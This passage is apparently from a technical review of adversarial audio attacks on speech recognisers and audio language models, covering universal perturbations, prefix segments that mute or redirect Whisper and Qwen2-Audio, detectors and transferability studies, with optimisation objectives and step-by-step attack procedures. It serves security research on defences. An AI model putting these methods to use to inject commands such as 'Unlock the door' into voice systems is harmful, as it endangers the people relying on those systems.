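Chance matters less. With 200 clips, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so sampling error alone could explain a small difference but not one of 15 points.

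### What WaveGuard missed

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector based on the observation that adversarial transcripts change easily when the audio is processed. The detector compares the transcript of a recording with that of a processed copy. DeepSpeech transcribed one of Carlini and Wagner's recordings as "browse to evil dot com". After each sample was rounded to 6 bits, it transcribed almost exactly what the speaker had said.

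The detector can use several transformations. Besides rounding the samples, Hussain and colleagues lowered the sampling rate and raised it again, filtered out low and high frequencies, rebuilt the sound from a mel spectrogram, and rebuilt it from a simple model of the vocal tract. They tested the detector on 100 Common Voice clips. The area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) depended on the kind of attack:

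| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Untargeted universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and restore the sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Round to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Filter | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Rebuild from a mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Rebuild from a vocal-tract model | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The untargeted perturbation was harder to detect because it distorts the original sentence instead of replacing it with a very different one. The transcript therefore changes less when the transformation weakens the perturbation.

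Wu and Rajan's recordings were even harder to detect, with AUCs of 0.52–0.56, only just above chance. Their method changes the transcript less than a universal perturbation that disrupts whole sentences, and its errors are likely to survive the transformation. If deleting maskees makes a recogniser write "on" instead of "off", rounding the samples doesn't restore the missing sound, so both transcripts contain the same mistake.

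A weak attack would also produce a low AUC. If the recogniser makes the same error with or without the attack, the altered recording behaves like a clean one and WaveGuard has nothing to detect. The low AUC therefore can't show by itself that the attack is both harmful and well hidden. Scoring only the clips that the recogniser transcribed correctly before the attack would separate weak attacks from harmful, well-hidden ones.

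The scores for the rival attacks raise another doubt. Wu and Rajan report AUCs of 0.65 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.67 for the Kenansville attack, but Hussain and colleagues had detected Carlini and Wagner's recordings almost perfectly with every transformation they tried. Wu and Rajan may have used a less suitable setting, since Hussain and colleagues also found that most of the transformations fail if the compression is too light or too heavy. Wu and Rajan's figures may also include Sphinx and Google, where recordings made for DeepSpeech have little effect to detect. In either case, the detector performed badly on the attack it handles best, which makes it a poor test of a new one.

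The Kenansville attack similarly evaded another detector, which compares the transcript of the first half of a recording with the first half of the full transcript. The detector's AUC was 0.527 on this attack, against 0.936 on the attacks in its original evaluation. Abdullah and colleagues had removed the 20% of altered recordings for which Google returned no text, since two empty transcripts always match.

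A defense can repair the sound instead of detecting the attack. *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems* (2021) describes a neural network that cleans recordings before DeepSpeech transcribes them. In one test, the network reduced the word error rate under the Kenansville attack by about 7.7%, a modest gain.

### Recognisers of 2025 and 2026

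There is little direct evidence on current recognisers. Wu's 2025 thesis tests only DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's service. DeepSpeech and Sphinx are out of date, and Google can replace the model behind its service at any time. The success rates of 80–99% are therefore weak evidence about Whisper or the recognisers that now outperform it.

The indirect evidence suggests a smaller effect. In Olivier and Raj's tests, the Kenansville attack did little to Transformers and wav2vec 2.0, even though it removes some sound that people can hear. Deleting only masked sound is a gentler change. It also resembles MP3 compression, so a recogniser trained on large amounts of compressed audio has been trained on speech without precise masked sound. Raising maskees to the threshold is a larger change and less like compression, and the Kenansville tests provide no evidence about its effect.

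*Dompteur* learned to ignore masked sound by training on filtered audio, and its WER was 6.1% with the filter on and 6.3% with it off. The filter should also undo much of Wu and Rajan's attack, because it would silence a maskee whether the attacker had raised it to the threshold, deleted it or left it alone. The filtered recordings would not match exactly, because the filter calculates its threshold from the altered recording, and the raised sound can shift that threshold slightly. An attacker could raise the maskees a little further, but people could then hear the added sound.

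## One perturbation for any recording

Carlini and Wagner fitted each perturbation to an existing recording, so their attack cannot target speech that has not yet been spoken. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker calculates one fixed signal in advance and adds it to any recording.

### Optimising over many recordings

To build a universal perturbation, an attacker collects recordings x_1, …, x_m and searches for a single δ that works on as many of them as possible. For a targeted attack with target text t, the problem is

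minimise Σ_j L(f(x_j + δ), t) subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε

An untargeted attack instead maximises the sum of the losses for the correct transcripts. Changes that help the attack on one recording and hurt it on another tend to cancel out, which leaves those that work on most speech. But *Hearing the Unspoken* points out that a perturbation calculated without any knowledge of the recording can't exploit that recording's weaknesses.

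Universality differs from transfer because a universal perturbation has to work on new speech, but not necessarily on recognisers other than the one the attacker optimised it against.

Perturbations made for a single recording rarely work on other speech. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) made five such perturbations to stop an encoder-decoder recogniser from producing any text. On unseen recordings, they worked on average 0.7% of the time in one LibriSpeech test set and 2.7% in the other.

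### An untargeted perturbation for DeepSpeech

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, built a universal perturbation for Mozilla's DeepSpeech. They counted a success only if the character error rate (CER) between DeepSpeech's transcripts of the clean and altered clips exceeded 50%. This threshold is much stricter than counting any error, and comparing the two transcripts keeps DeepSpeech's ordinary mistakes from counting as successes.

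The procedure builds the perturbation up clip by clip:

1. Start with δ = 0. The signal is 150,000 samples long, or about nine seconds. For each clip, cut it to length or pad it with zeros.
2. Add δ to the next of 5,000 training clips from Common Voice. If the transcript already differs enough from the original, go on to the next clip.
3. Otherwise, look for a small extra signal r that pushes the CER past 50%. Each step moves every sample by the same amount in the direction that raises the CTC loss of the original transcript, with a penalty on the energy of r.
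4. Add r to δ and cut back any sample that exceeds the limit ε.
5. Keep going through the clips until δ succeeds on the desired share of a separate validation set.

Neekhara and colleagues then tested the finished perturbations with unseen Common Voice clips on DeepSpeech and a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network.

| Limit ε (16-bit steps) | Mean peak level relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
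|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

On DeepSpeech, the perturbation worked almost as well on new clips as on the training clips (89.1% against 89.5% at a limit of 300). Random noise with the same limit succeeded far less often. Neekhara and colleagues report the same success rate, 80.47% at a limit of 200, for training sets of 1,000 and 5,000 clips. The smaller set may therefore be enough, although the identical figures may be a copying error.

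Some of the apparent transfer to WaveNet may simply be the effect of louder noise, since raising the limit from 300 to 400 added 21 percentage points on WaveNet but did not improve the attack on DeepSpeech. A random-noise test on WaveNet would have settled this, but the published comparison covers only DeepSpeech. An attacker can also design a universal perturbation to transfer. *DUAP* (2026) describes an earlier method, AdvDDoS, that does this by optimising the perturbation on several surrogate models.

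Universal perturbations are often easy to hear. This one worked best at −32 dB, the conventional limit that Vadillo and Santana found unreliable. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) also notes that a universal perturbation still has to be fairly large, which adds noticeable noise.

### Adding a signal or playing it first

Lu and colleagues tried to do something harder, which was to make every recording produce the same chosen text. They compared three designs with the same type of encoder: LAS (Listen, Attend and Spell), CTC and RNN-T. An RNN-T (recurrent neural network transducer) processes the audio in order, as CTC does, but also uses its earlier output to predict the next symbol.

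The signal was four seconds long. In one version, Lu and colleagues added it to the start of the speech. In the other, they prepended it, so that the speech began only after it had finished and remained unaltered. They made no attempt to keep the signal quiet, and in the main tests allowed it the full 16-bit range. These are the success rates on LibriSpeech's cleaner test set:

| Target | Position of the signal | LAS | RNN-T | CTC |
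|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | Added | 99.4% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| No text | Prepended | 99.5% | 41.2% | 1.3% |
| "thank you" | Added | 98.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| "thank you" | Prepended | 99.9% | 35.7% | 0% |

Both the prepended and the added perturbation worked against LAS. Its attention focused on the perturbed opening, and the decoder output the target and ended the transcript without covering the rest of the recording. The prepended signal could do this at −31 dB relative to the speech, while the added one had to be louder, at −8 dB.

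RNN-T and CTC can't skip ahead like this. If the speech lasts longer than the added signal, they still have to process the clean frames that follow, and the success rate on RNN-T dropped sharply for recordings over four seconds. The prepended signal worked about equally well on RNN-T at every length. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that it puts the decoder's recurrent network into a bad state before the speech starts.

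They attribute CTC's resistance to its assumption that each output symbol is independent of the others given the audio. This can't be the whole explanation, because the encoder still combines information from different parts of the recording. CTC also did worst in an untargeted version of the attack, where any error would do. Its word error rate (WER) reached 106%, compared with 88% for RNN-T and 76% for LAS.

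An attacker can also add a phrase to a CTC transcript while leaving the rest nearly unchanged. *GhostPrefix*, an attack by Liu and colleagues, uses a prefix about one second long. On five CTC models, it put "Give me a wrong answer" at the start of 94–99.9% of transcripts, and the text after it differed from the normal transcript by only 1–4% of words. Liu and colleagues report replacing the whole transcript only for encoder-decoder models, with success rates of 84–99.6%.

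Prepending any audio, even silence, can cause errors. Four seconds of pure silence raised the WER of LAS from 4.9% to 11.9% and that of RNN-T from 2.6% to 4.5%, but left CTC at 3.6%. The silence-padded recordings are therefore the right baseline for an untargeted prefix attack on LAS. This problem affects the exact-match results for "thank you" much less, since silence before speech is unlikely to replace the whole transcript with that phrase.

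Success also fell as the target got longer. On LAS, a prepended signal produced "hello" almost every time and "to be or not to be" about 70% of the time. Extending the target to "to be or not to be that is the question" cut success to about 2%. The signals contained sounds resembling the target words, so some may have worked partly because they contained a distorted spoken version of the target.

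### Muting Whisper

Whisper's decoder stops when it outputs a special end-of-text token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that makes this token come first, so that the transcript is empty:

maximise Σ_j ln P(y_1 = end of text | δ followed by x_j) subject to |δ_i| ≤ 0.02

The attack only has to control one token. The segment lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and its peak amplitude is at most 2% of full scale. It probably sounds like a short burst of static.

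They trained a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, on one part of LibriSpeech and tested it on another. The trained segments muted 97.8–99.7% of the recordings, while random segments muted none. The failures were mostly long recordings. On the multilingual medium model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the successes. The attack still cut these longer transcripts to about 25 words, mainly by deleting text.

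Similar prefixes can change the task a model performs. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) made the medium model translate French into English when it was set to transcribe. A segment with the same length and peak limit as the muting segment produced English for only 43% of clips, while a 5.12-second segment with effectively no limit on loudness did so for 98%. The stronger signal affected more clips, but each clip still came out almost entirely in French or almost entirely in English.

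Larger models may also need longer segments. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, which connects a Whisper encoder to a large language model. A 0.64-second segment muted nothing, while a 3.2-second segment muted nearly every LibriSpeech recording.

### New speakers, languages and rooms

Raina and colleagues tested the LibriSpeech segments on three other English datasets without retraining them.

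| Dataset | Type of speech | Muted recordings across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 97.8–99.7% |
| TED-LIUM 3 | Conference talks | 93.1–99.9% |
| MGB | BBC television | 93.5–99.9% |
| Artie Bias | Volunteers' recordings from Common Voice | 92.4–100% |

This is good evidence that the segments don't depend on particular voices, sentences or ways of speaking. Short recordings may have helped the attack on MGB and Artie Bias, where they average about nine words, half as many as in LibriSpeech. But the attack also muted at least 93% of the talks, which are longer than the LibriSpeech recordings.

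An overall rate can hide differences between groups of speakers. Artie Bias was designed to reveal such differences, but Raina and colleagues give only one figure per model. Ma and colleagues found that an attacker can train a segment whose effect depends strongly on the voice that follows it. One of their segments muted 92% of women's recordings on Qwen2-Audio but only 15% of men's.

Changing the language and the task weakened the muting attack much more than changing the dataset. When Whisper translated French, German, Russian or Korean speech into English, the segments still muted at least 94% of recordings on the tiny model, but only 11–51% on the medium one. French had the lowest rate on the medium model, and Korean had the highest on the small model. These results fit poorly with Raina and colleagues' suggestion that the attack works less well on languages further from English.

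These tests changed the language and the task together. Ma and colleagues changed them separately on Qwen2-Audio. Asking for a French translation of English audiobooks instead of a transcript barely affected the attack, which had a 99.7% success rate. The rate was 74% when the model was asked to transcribe German speech. The language therefore mattered more than the task, at least for that model.

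A single added perturbation can also work across many recordings. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) used LibriSpeech to train a signal that moved the output of Qwen2-Audio's encoder towards its output for a synthetic voice speaking the target. The signal for "Unlock the door" produced exactly that text for 94.5% of difficult LibriSpeech recordings and 97.7% of telephone-style recordings with American, British and Australian accents. It succeeded on 85.5% of one-second spoken commands, which leave little room for the signal. The signal for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" succeeded less often, 61–79% of the time, even though Ziv and colleagues accepted alternative spellings.

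All these dataset tests are limited because a program joined or added a perfect copy of the attack signal to each file. The speech came from many microphones and rooms, so poor recording conditions could affect it without damaging the attack. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary distance, background noise or recording conditions in a controlled way.

*GhostPrefix* provides the missing test by playing prefixes through a loudspeaker to a recording laptop. Liu and colleagues trained the prefixes with 271 measured room responses, random silences around the prefix, and noise. Indoors, the loudspeaker and laptop were 20 cm apart; in a car, the loudspeaker was near the driver's seat and the laptop was on the passenger seat. On Whisper's base model, the prefix inserted the chosen phrase in 92% of trials in a quiet office, 90% in a noisier flat and 83% in a moving car. Liu and colleagues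 also report high success against five live speakers, some of them non-native, whose voices were not in the training data. The other trials used only two speech recordings in the rooms and one in the car. Listeners rated the prefixes, which imitate sounds such as phone notifications, at 2.4–2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real sounds.

### Defences and other Whisper models

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) repeated the muting attack on two small English-only models and tested simple defences on one of them. Mu-law compression, a standard telephone encoding, had no effect. A filter that removed frequencies above roughly 6.5–7 kHz weakened the attack most, but the attacker had not prepared for it, and most of the results come from a single run. *GhostPrefix* trains with random filters that cut off between 4 and 8 kHz, so this defence may not stop an attacker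 who expects it. Liu and colleagues found that short clicks or claps over the prefix noticeably reduced its success, while steady white noise barely affected it.

A second recogniser may be a better check, because muting segments rarely work on a model they were not made for. Raina and colleagues' segment for the tiny model muted 0% of recordings on the base, small and medium models, and their segment for the medium model also muted 0% on smaller models. Wong and Shen also found no transfer between their two models, although the segments muted 80–95% of recordings on the models they were made for.

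Raina and colleagues attribute the segments' failure to transfer between models to the end-of-text token having no real sound, so different models may represent it differently. They compared the token's position relative to ordinary tokens in each model's vocabulary. Between the English-only tiny and base models, its position differed by 12.1 on their scale, against an average of 3.5 for ordinary tokens. But between the multilingual tiny and medium models, it differed by 4.2, less than the 6.2 for ordinary tokens, and the segments still failed to transfer.

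An attacker who knows which recognisers a service uses could train one segment against all of them. Raina and colleagues tried this with four English-only models. Their segment muted 95% of recordings on the tiny model and 98% on medium, but none on base or small.

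## Why attacks failed to transfer between identically trained recognisers

The segments that muted one version of Whisper did not work on the others, but those versions differ in size and may have learned different features. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues trained copies of DeepSpeech with the same design, settings and data. Attacks made for one copy still never produced the chosen phrase on another.

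### No transfer between copies of DeepSpeech

The survey team trained nine recognisers on LibriSpeech that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to perturb them towards 11 target sentences, such as "open the door". They saved several versions of each recording during the optimisation, which gave them 17,243 adversarial recordings. They tested each one on eight copies with other seeds and on a copy trained with the same seed. None of these copies output the target sentence or ranked it among its ten most likely transcripts.

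The team then tried projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and cuts back any sample that exceeds a limit. This produced another 239,968 recordings, all with a confidence above 0.9 on the model they were made for. None of them transferred either. The evidence is weaker than these totals suggest, since 98 recordings and 11 targets allow only 1,078 combinations. Even so, a true transfer rate of 1% would almost certainly have produced some successes.

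Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failures to the graphics processors used for training. These can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding slightly, so two networks trained with the same seed still end up with different weights. This explains why the copies differ, but not why attacks fail to transfer between them. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, copies of a small image network agreed only 89% of the time, yet attacks transferred between them every time.

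The survey's other experiment used much easier targets. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", the recogniser's second-ranked transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb", and the attacker only has to get that transcript ranked first.

| Target | Transfer, low-confidence attack | Transfer, high-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% |
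| Unrelated sentence | 0% | 0% |

High-confidence recordings transfer better because they lie further past the point at which the surrogate's transcript changes, which leaves some margin for a victim whose transcript changes at a slightly different point. They are also noisier, and Carlini and Wagner's attack removes the margin by reducing the perturbation's loudness until it only just works. The survey notes that attacks hidden by masking have the same weakness.

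### Changing one part of a small recogniser at a time

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause with an ablation study, removing or changing one part of a system at a time. They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they could not tell which parts mattered.

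They therefore built a recogniser simple enough for some attacks to transfer. It had about 250,000 parameters and recognised nine spoken digits in one-second clips. Like DeepSpeech, it computed MFCCs, passed them through a recurrent network, which carries information from each frame to the next, and output a character for every frame. The researchers trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed. They attacked only clips that all five transcribed correctly, trying each of the other digits as the target, and saved the result every 50 steps up to 500. This gave 4,050 adversarial samples, each with a confidence above 0.99.

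An attack counted as transferred if the victim model output the target digit. The transfer rate averaged 42% across the copies. The researchers then made six separate changes and retrained five copies each time.

| Version | Transfer | Accuracy | Agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42% | 95% | 92% |
| Images in place of audio | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| MFCCs removed | 60% | 95% | 94% |
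| Recurrent layer removed | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| One label for the whole clip | 99% | – | – |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% | 92% | 87% |
| Four digits instead of one | 4% | 95% | 86% |

The largest increase in transfer came from replacing the string of characters with a single label, which leaves the network only one decision to get wrong. In the control, the victim has to produce the attacker's characters frame by frame, and a few wrong frames can turn one word into another. Merging repeated letters removes some of these errors, but every letter still has to appear in the right order.

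Replacing the recurrent layer with a convolutional one had nearly as large an effect. The researchers suspected the recurrent layer because speech recognisers have it and image networks do not, and because attacks on other recurrent models had also failed to transfer. They describe the modified network as making a separate decision for each stretch of sound instead of mapping one sequence to another. A likely reason for the effect, which they did not test, is that a recurrent network carries a small difference between two copies forward into later frames.

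They argue that MFCCs discard fine spectral detail and so help the network learn smoother decision boundaries (the points at which its output changes). As evidence, they report that the transfer rate stayed constant with MFCCs but fell without them, from 65% after 50 steps of the attack to 57% after 500, as if the perturbation were becoming too specific to the surrogate.

With the larger vocabulary, the victim has more possible wrong outputs. The copies also agreed less often on ordinary recordings, but the researchers consider a five-point fall in agreement too small to explain the whole drop in transfer. Chance may explain some of the drop, because a random wrong output will match the target one time in eight with nine digits, but only one time in 29 with 30 words.

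The 19% transfer rate for images comes from a system designed for sound. The researchers flattened each picture of a handwritten digit into a list of 16,384 numbers and fed it through the audio pipeline, including the MFCC stage. Vertically adjacent pixels ended up 128 places apart, which creates periodic patterns that no spoken digit has. The researchers suggest that this affected the features and made the decision boundary more robust. With an ordinary image network of about the same size, the transfer rate was 100%.

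### Why longer phrases transfer less often

A targeted attack fails if even one word is wrong. Suppose each word in a ten-word phrase transfers independently with probability 0.9. The whole phrase then transfers 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. At 0.7 per word, it transfers 3% of the time, although a score that gave credit for each correct word would still be 70%.

The digit experiment fits this arithmetic closely. If one digit transfers 42% of the time, four independent digits should all transfer 0.42⁴, or 3.1%, of the time, and the measured rate was 4%. The number of words that have to be right may therefore be enough to explain why longer phrases transfer less often. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and if they cluster in the same recordings, more phrases will transfer intact for the same average success rate per word.

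The length of the target phrase alone cannot explain the failures on DeepSpeech. If each word had a 42% chance of transferring, the three-word phrase "Open the door" would transfer about 7% of the time. The survey team used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 2,253 recordings with that target, and none transferred. The chance per word must be far lower on a full-sized recogniser.

### From nine digits to real speech

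Abdullah and colleagues argue that real recognisers combine all these obstacles with much larger networks, so existing optimised attacks are unlikely to transfer between them. In their only reported full-scale test of a single factor, they trained several copies of wav2letter, a recogniser without a recurrent layer, on LibriSpeech. Again no attacks transferred, so the test did not reproduce the result from the small models. They take this as evidence that size and complexity are enough to keep the transfer rate at zero. They would also have seen this if the recurrent layer mattered only in small networks, because a rate that is already zero cannot be used to tell whether an obstacle is present.

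The small models were also easier to attack because the attack penalised the perturbation's energy but set no limit on its amplitude. The researchers do not report how loud the perturbations were, so the 42% may include some that listeners would notice at once.

Olivier and Raj provide a better test on larger models. They transferred Carlini and Wagner's perturbations between LSTM and Transformer recognisers and measured the WER against the target, where 0% means the attack fully succeeded. The WER was 96% from a Transformer to an LSTM and 108% from an LSTM to a Transformer, so having no recurrent layer in one of the models did not help. It was still 86% between two LSTM recognisers that had the same encoder and differed only in how they turned its output into text. Untargeted perturbations transferred easily between those two and raised the victim's WER against the true text to 121%. The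 attack could corrupt the shared encoder's output but could not control the text another decoder produced from it. Only wav2vec 2.0 models, which use self-supervised pretraining, allowed partial transfer of chosen phrases.

The ablation study also claims that five of the six factors improve accuracy as well as robustness, so developers will tend to keep them. Its own figures give little support for this. Accuracy was 95% with and without MFCCs, and removing the recurrent layer lowered it by one point. A large vocabulary and long sequences are things a general-purpose recogniser has to handle, not improvements in accuracy. Some developers had also dropped two of the supposed safeguards, MFCCs and recurrent layers, before the study appeared. In Olivier and Raj's tests, two wav2vec 2.0 models, which have neither, had WERs of 2.9% and 3.5% on clean speech, against 5.0% and 6.2% for the LSTM recognisers.

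### Perturbations that survive noise

*SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), another survey, disputes the finding. It argues that the earlier perturbations were fitted too closely to one copy of DeepSpeech, and that robustness matters more than how similar the two models are. To test this, the researchers attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with the same gradient method, but added random noise during optimisation and limited the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They used two-second clips of a song and ten commands.

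Five commands transferred to at least one other system. For "where is my car", 140 of 141 successful recordings also worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 and 0.3.0. For "how is the weather" and "open the front door", about one in six did. The other two commands transferred only to Microsoft's service.

The recordings were noisy, with SNRs of about 4 to 12 dB. The researchers also counted a success if the phrase appeared among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts. This loose criterion cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues also checked the top ten and found nothing. The 141 recordings are successive versions of one attack on one clip, so they show that transfer is possible but not how often it would succeed on other recordings.

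The same researchers noticed that a perturbation can make DeepSpeech transcribe about 120 milliseconds of sound as "weather", though nobody could say the word in anywhere near that time. Such features may exploit how one network aligns letters with audio frames and have no effect on another network. Two-second clips gave timings closer to real speech and transferred better than clips of other lengths, but the researchers left the effect of timing for later work.

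Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, also added random noise at every step, and tested 20 recordings on three commercial services. Without noise, one or two transferred. With random values of up to 4,000 added to the samples, eight to ten did. None transferred at 12,500, but 11 or 12 did at 20,000, where the noise drowned out the original recording. Guo and colleagues describe a gradual rise followed by a fall, which does not match the zero at 12,500. They queried the services every ten steps and counted a recording if any version of it worked, so these rates are higher than an attacker with a single attempt could expect.

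Their explanation is similar to the sequence argument, but with phonemes instead of words. Every phoneme has to cross the victim's decision boundary, and some are harder to move than others, though which ones varies between models. They infer that these boundaries are irregular in speech recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues, by contrast, say that MFCCs hinder transfer by making boundaries smoother. Both explanations could be true of different parts of a system, but neither team measured the boundaries directly.

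*Time Shuffle* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, with the amplitude limit held constant. It made untargeted attacks on wav2vec 2.0, then tested the resulting recordings on two other recognisers: a Conformer, which combines convolution with a Transformer, and a CRDNN, which includes a recurrent network. The noise-injection attack in the table is an earlier method for speech classification.

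| Attack | WER on wav2vec 2.0 (surrogate) | WER on Conformer | WER on CRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 144% | 12% | 16% |
| Noise injection | 36% | 17% | 19% |
| Shuffling within phonemes | 170% | 25% | 26% |

Noise injection did a quarter as much damage to the surrogate as the plain attack but more to both victims, as expected if the plain attack had overfitted to the surrogate. Deng and colleagues' own method cuts each phoneme into three pieces, shuffles them and adds the gradient from the shuffled copies to the gradient from the original audio. It relies on their finding that wav2vec 2.0 still recognised about 80% of words in shuffled speech, so very short features must carry much of the information. Their attack was stronger on the surrogate as well as on the victims, so reduced overfitting cannot be the whole reason it transferred better.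 Both victims still transcribed most words correctly, and the attack was not designed to produce a chosen phrase.

### Building the attack on several surrogates

An attacker can also avoid overfitting to one model by optimising the perturbation against several. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that a perturbation effective against several surrogates must use features they have in common, and an unseen victim model may share those features.

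Guo and colleagues combined DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo. The models' gradients differ greatly in size, so adding them would let one model dominate. One version of the attack uses the gradient of a randomly chosen model at each step, and another gives less weight to models with large gradients. Dropout is an alternative that takes less computation. It switches off a random part of a single network at each step, so the surrogate is slightly different every time. When half the units were switched off, 11 to 13 of their 20 recordings transferred to the commercial services.

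The strongest result is from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They chose surrogates based on both convolutional networks and Transformers, since the first are better at capturing local detail and the second at capturing context. The attack has two main steps:

1. A speech synthesiser says the target command. The program adds this speech to the recording and searches for the lowest volume at which every surrogate still outputs the command.
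2. The program then refines the perturbation on one surrogate after another, in a new random order each round. Each update also uses information from the surrogates before it, so that a gain on one model does not undo the attack on the rest.

The attack had an average success rate of 100% across the 16 open-source recognisers tested, without querying any of them, at an average SNR of 19.7 dB. This contradicts the prediction that optimised attacks would not transfer a chosen phrase to real recognisers. But the perturbation starts as a quiet voice speaking the command, so it already contains sounds that any recogniser has learned to transcribe. Carlini and Wagner's attack starts with no perturbation and can produce sounds that only DeepSpeech transcribes as the chosen phrase. At 19.7 dB, the perturbation's average amplitude is also about 10% of the original recording's, well above the level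 that Olivier and Raj regard as imperceptible.

Using several surrogates helps much less when the perturbation must stay inaudible. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* kept its perturbations below the masking threshold and found no transfer even between three trained versions of the same noise-removal network. Perturbations built on several similar networks made an unseen network's output sound worse, but people could still understand the speech.

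## Why attacks transfer between self-supervised models

In Olivier and Raj's tests, attacks designed to produce a chosen phrase transferred, even partly, only between versions of wav2vec 2.0. These models go through self-supervised pretraining on unlabelled audio before they learn from transcripts. Olivier and colleagues then built a stronger attack, tried it on a wider range of recognisers, and concluded that attacks transfer because of the pretraining.

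### Pretraining on unlabelled speech

wav2vec 2.0 learns by filling in gaps. Pretraining hides about 49% of the vectors that its convolutional layers produce, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and a Transformer has to identify the missing sound from the rest. A separate module translates each original vector into a sound unit by picking one entry from each of two learned lists. Each list has 320 entries, so there are 102,400 possible units. For every hidden position, the Transformer's output c must resemble the true unit q more than it resembles 100 units from other hidden positions in the same recording:

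loss = −ln( e^(sim(c, q)/0.1) / Σ_k e^(sim(c, q_k)/0.1) )

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the sum covers all 101 candidates. If the similarity is 0.9 for the true unit and 0.5 for each of the others, the true unit gets a probability of 35% and the loss is 1.04. If the other similarities drop to 0.2, the probability rises to 92% and the loss falls to 0.09.

In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) train a nearly identical network to predict labels instead. These labels can be crude as long as they are consistent. A clustering program first sorts the frames of the training audio into 100 groups by their MFCCs, and the network predicts the group of each hidden frame. The program then clusters the trained network's features into 500 groups, and training starts again with the new labels.

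*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict, from a partly masked recording, the representations that the complete recording would produce. It uses no labels or separate sound units. Each representation contains information from the whole recording, while a sound unit describes only one moment.

To turn a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT network into a recogniser, developers add an output layer for characters and train the network on transcribed speech with the CTC loss. The convolutional layers stay fixed during this stage, so the recogniser's lowest-level features come entirely from unlabelled audio. This stage needs very little transcribed speech. Baevski and colleagues used ten minutes (48 recordings) and a language model to reach a WER of 4.8% on clean speech.

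### Pretrained models under direct attack

Pretraining does not make a recogniser easier to attack directly. When Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on each model, it succeeded against Transformers without pretraining as often as against wav2vec 2.0, and did so with slightly quieter perturbations.

A genetic attack uses no gradients. It maintains a population of altered recordings and favours those that give the correct transcript the highest loss. At an SNR of 20 dB, it raised the WER to 11–17% on wav2vec 2.0 and to 21–25% on the four recognisers without pretraining.

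Encoder-decoder models generally resisted attacks better than CTC models, but Olivier and Raj suspect that the encoder-decoder models merely appear more robust because their greater depth makes gradients less useful to the attacker.

### An attack designed to transfer

Olivier and colleagues changed Carlini and Wagner's attack to stop it from fitting one model too closely. In outline, they solve

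minimise L_1(x + δ, t) + L_2(x + δ, t) subject to |δ_i| ≤ 0.015

where L_1 and L_2 are the losses of two surrogate recognisers for the target text t. As in other attacks on several surrogates, the sum favours changes that work on both. It matters a great deal here: with a single surrogate, the word-level success rate on other models was often zero.

Olivier and colleagues also leave dropout on during the attack, although it normally runs only during training, so the perturbation can't depend on a few particular units.

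A third model's transcript determines when the optimisation stops. This model contributes no gradient, so its transcript shows whether the perturbation works beyond the two surrogates. Without this check, the optimiser could keep lowering the surrogates' losses without improving the attack on any other model.

The amplitude limit stays fixed, whereas in Carlini and Wagner's attack it shrinks after every success. After a success, the optimiser can keep making the target more probable within the same limit, which gives the attack some margin on a slightly different victim model.

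Olivier and colleagues attacked 85 LibriSpeech sentences at an average SNR of 30 dB.

| Victim models | Word-level targeted success |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on audio similar to the surrogates' | 50–81% |
| Pretrained on other audio (two models) | About 20% |
| No self-supervised pretraining (four models) | 6–8% |

These figures are the share of individual words that are correct, not of whole sentences. At 81%, only 12% of ten-word targets would be fully correct if errors fell on words independently.

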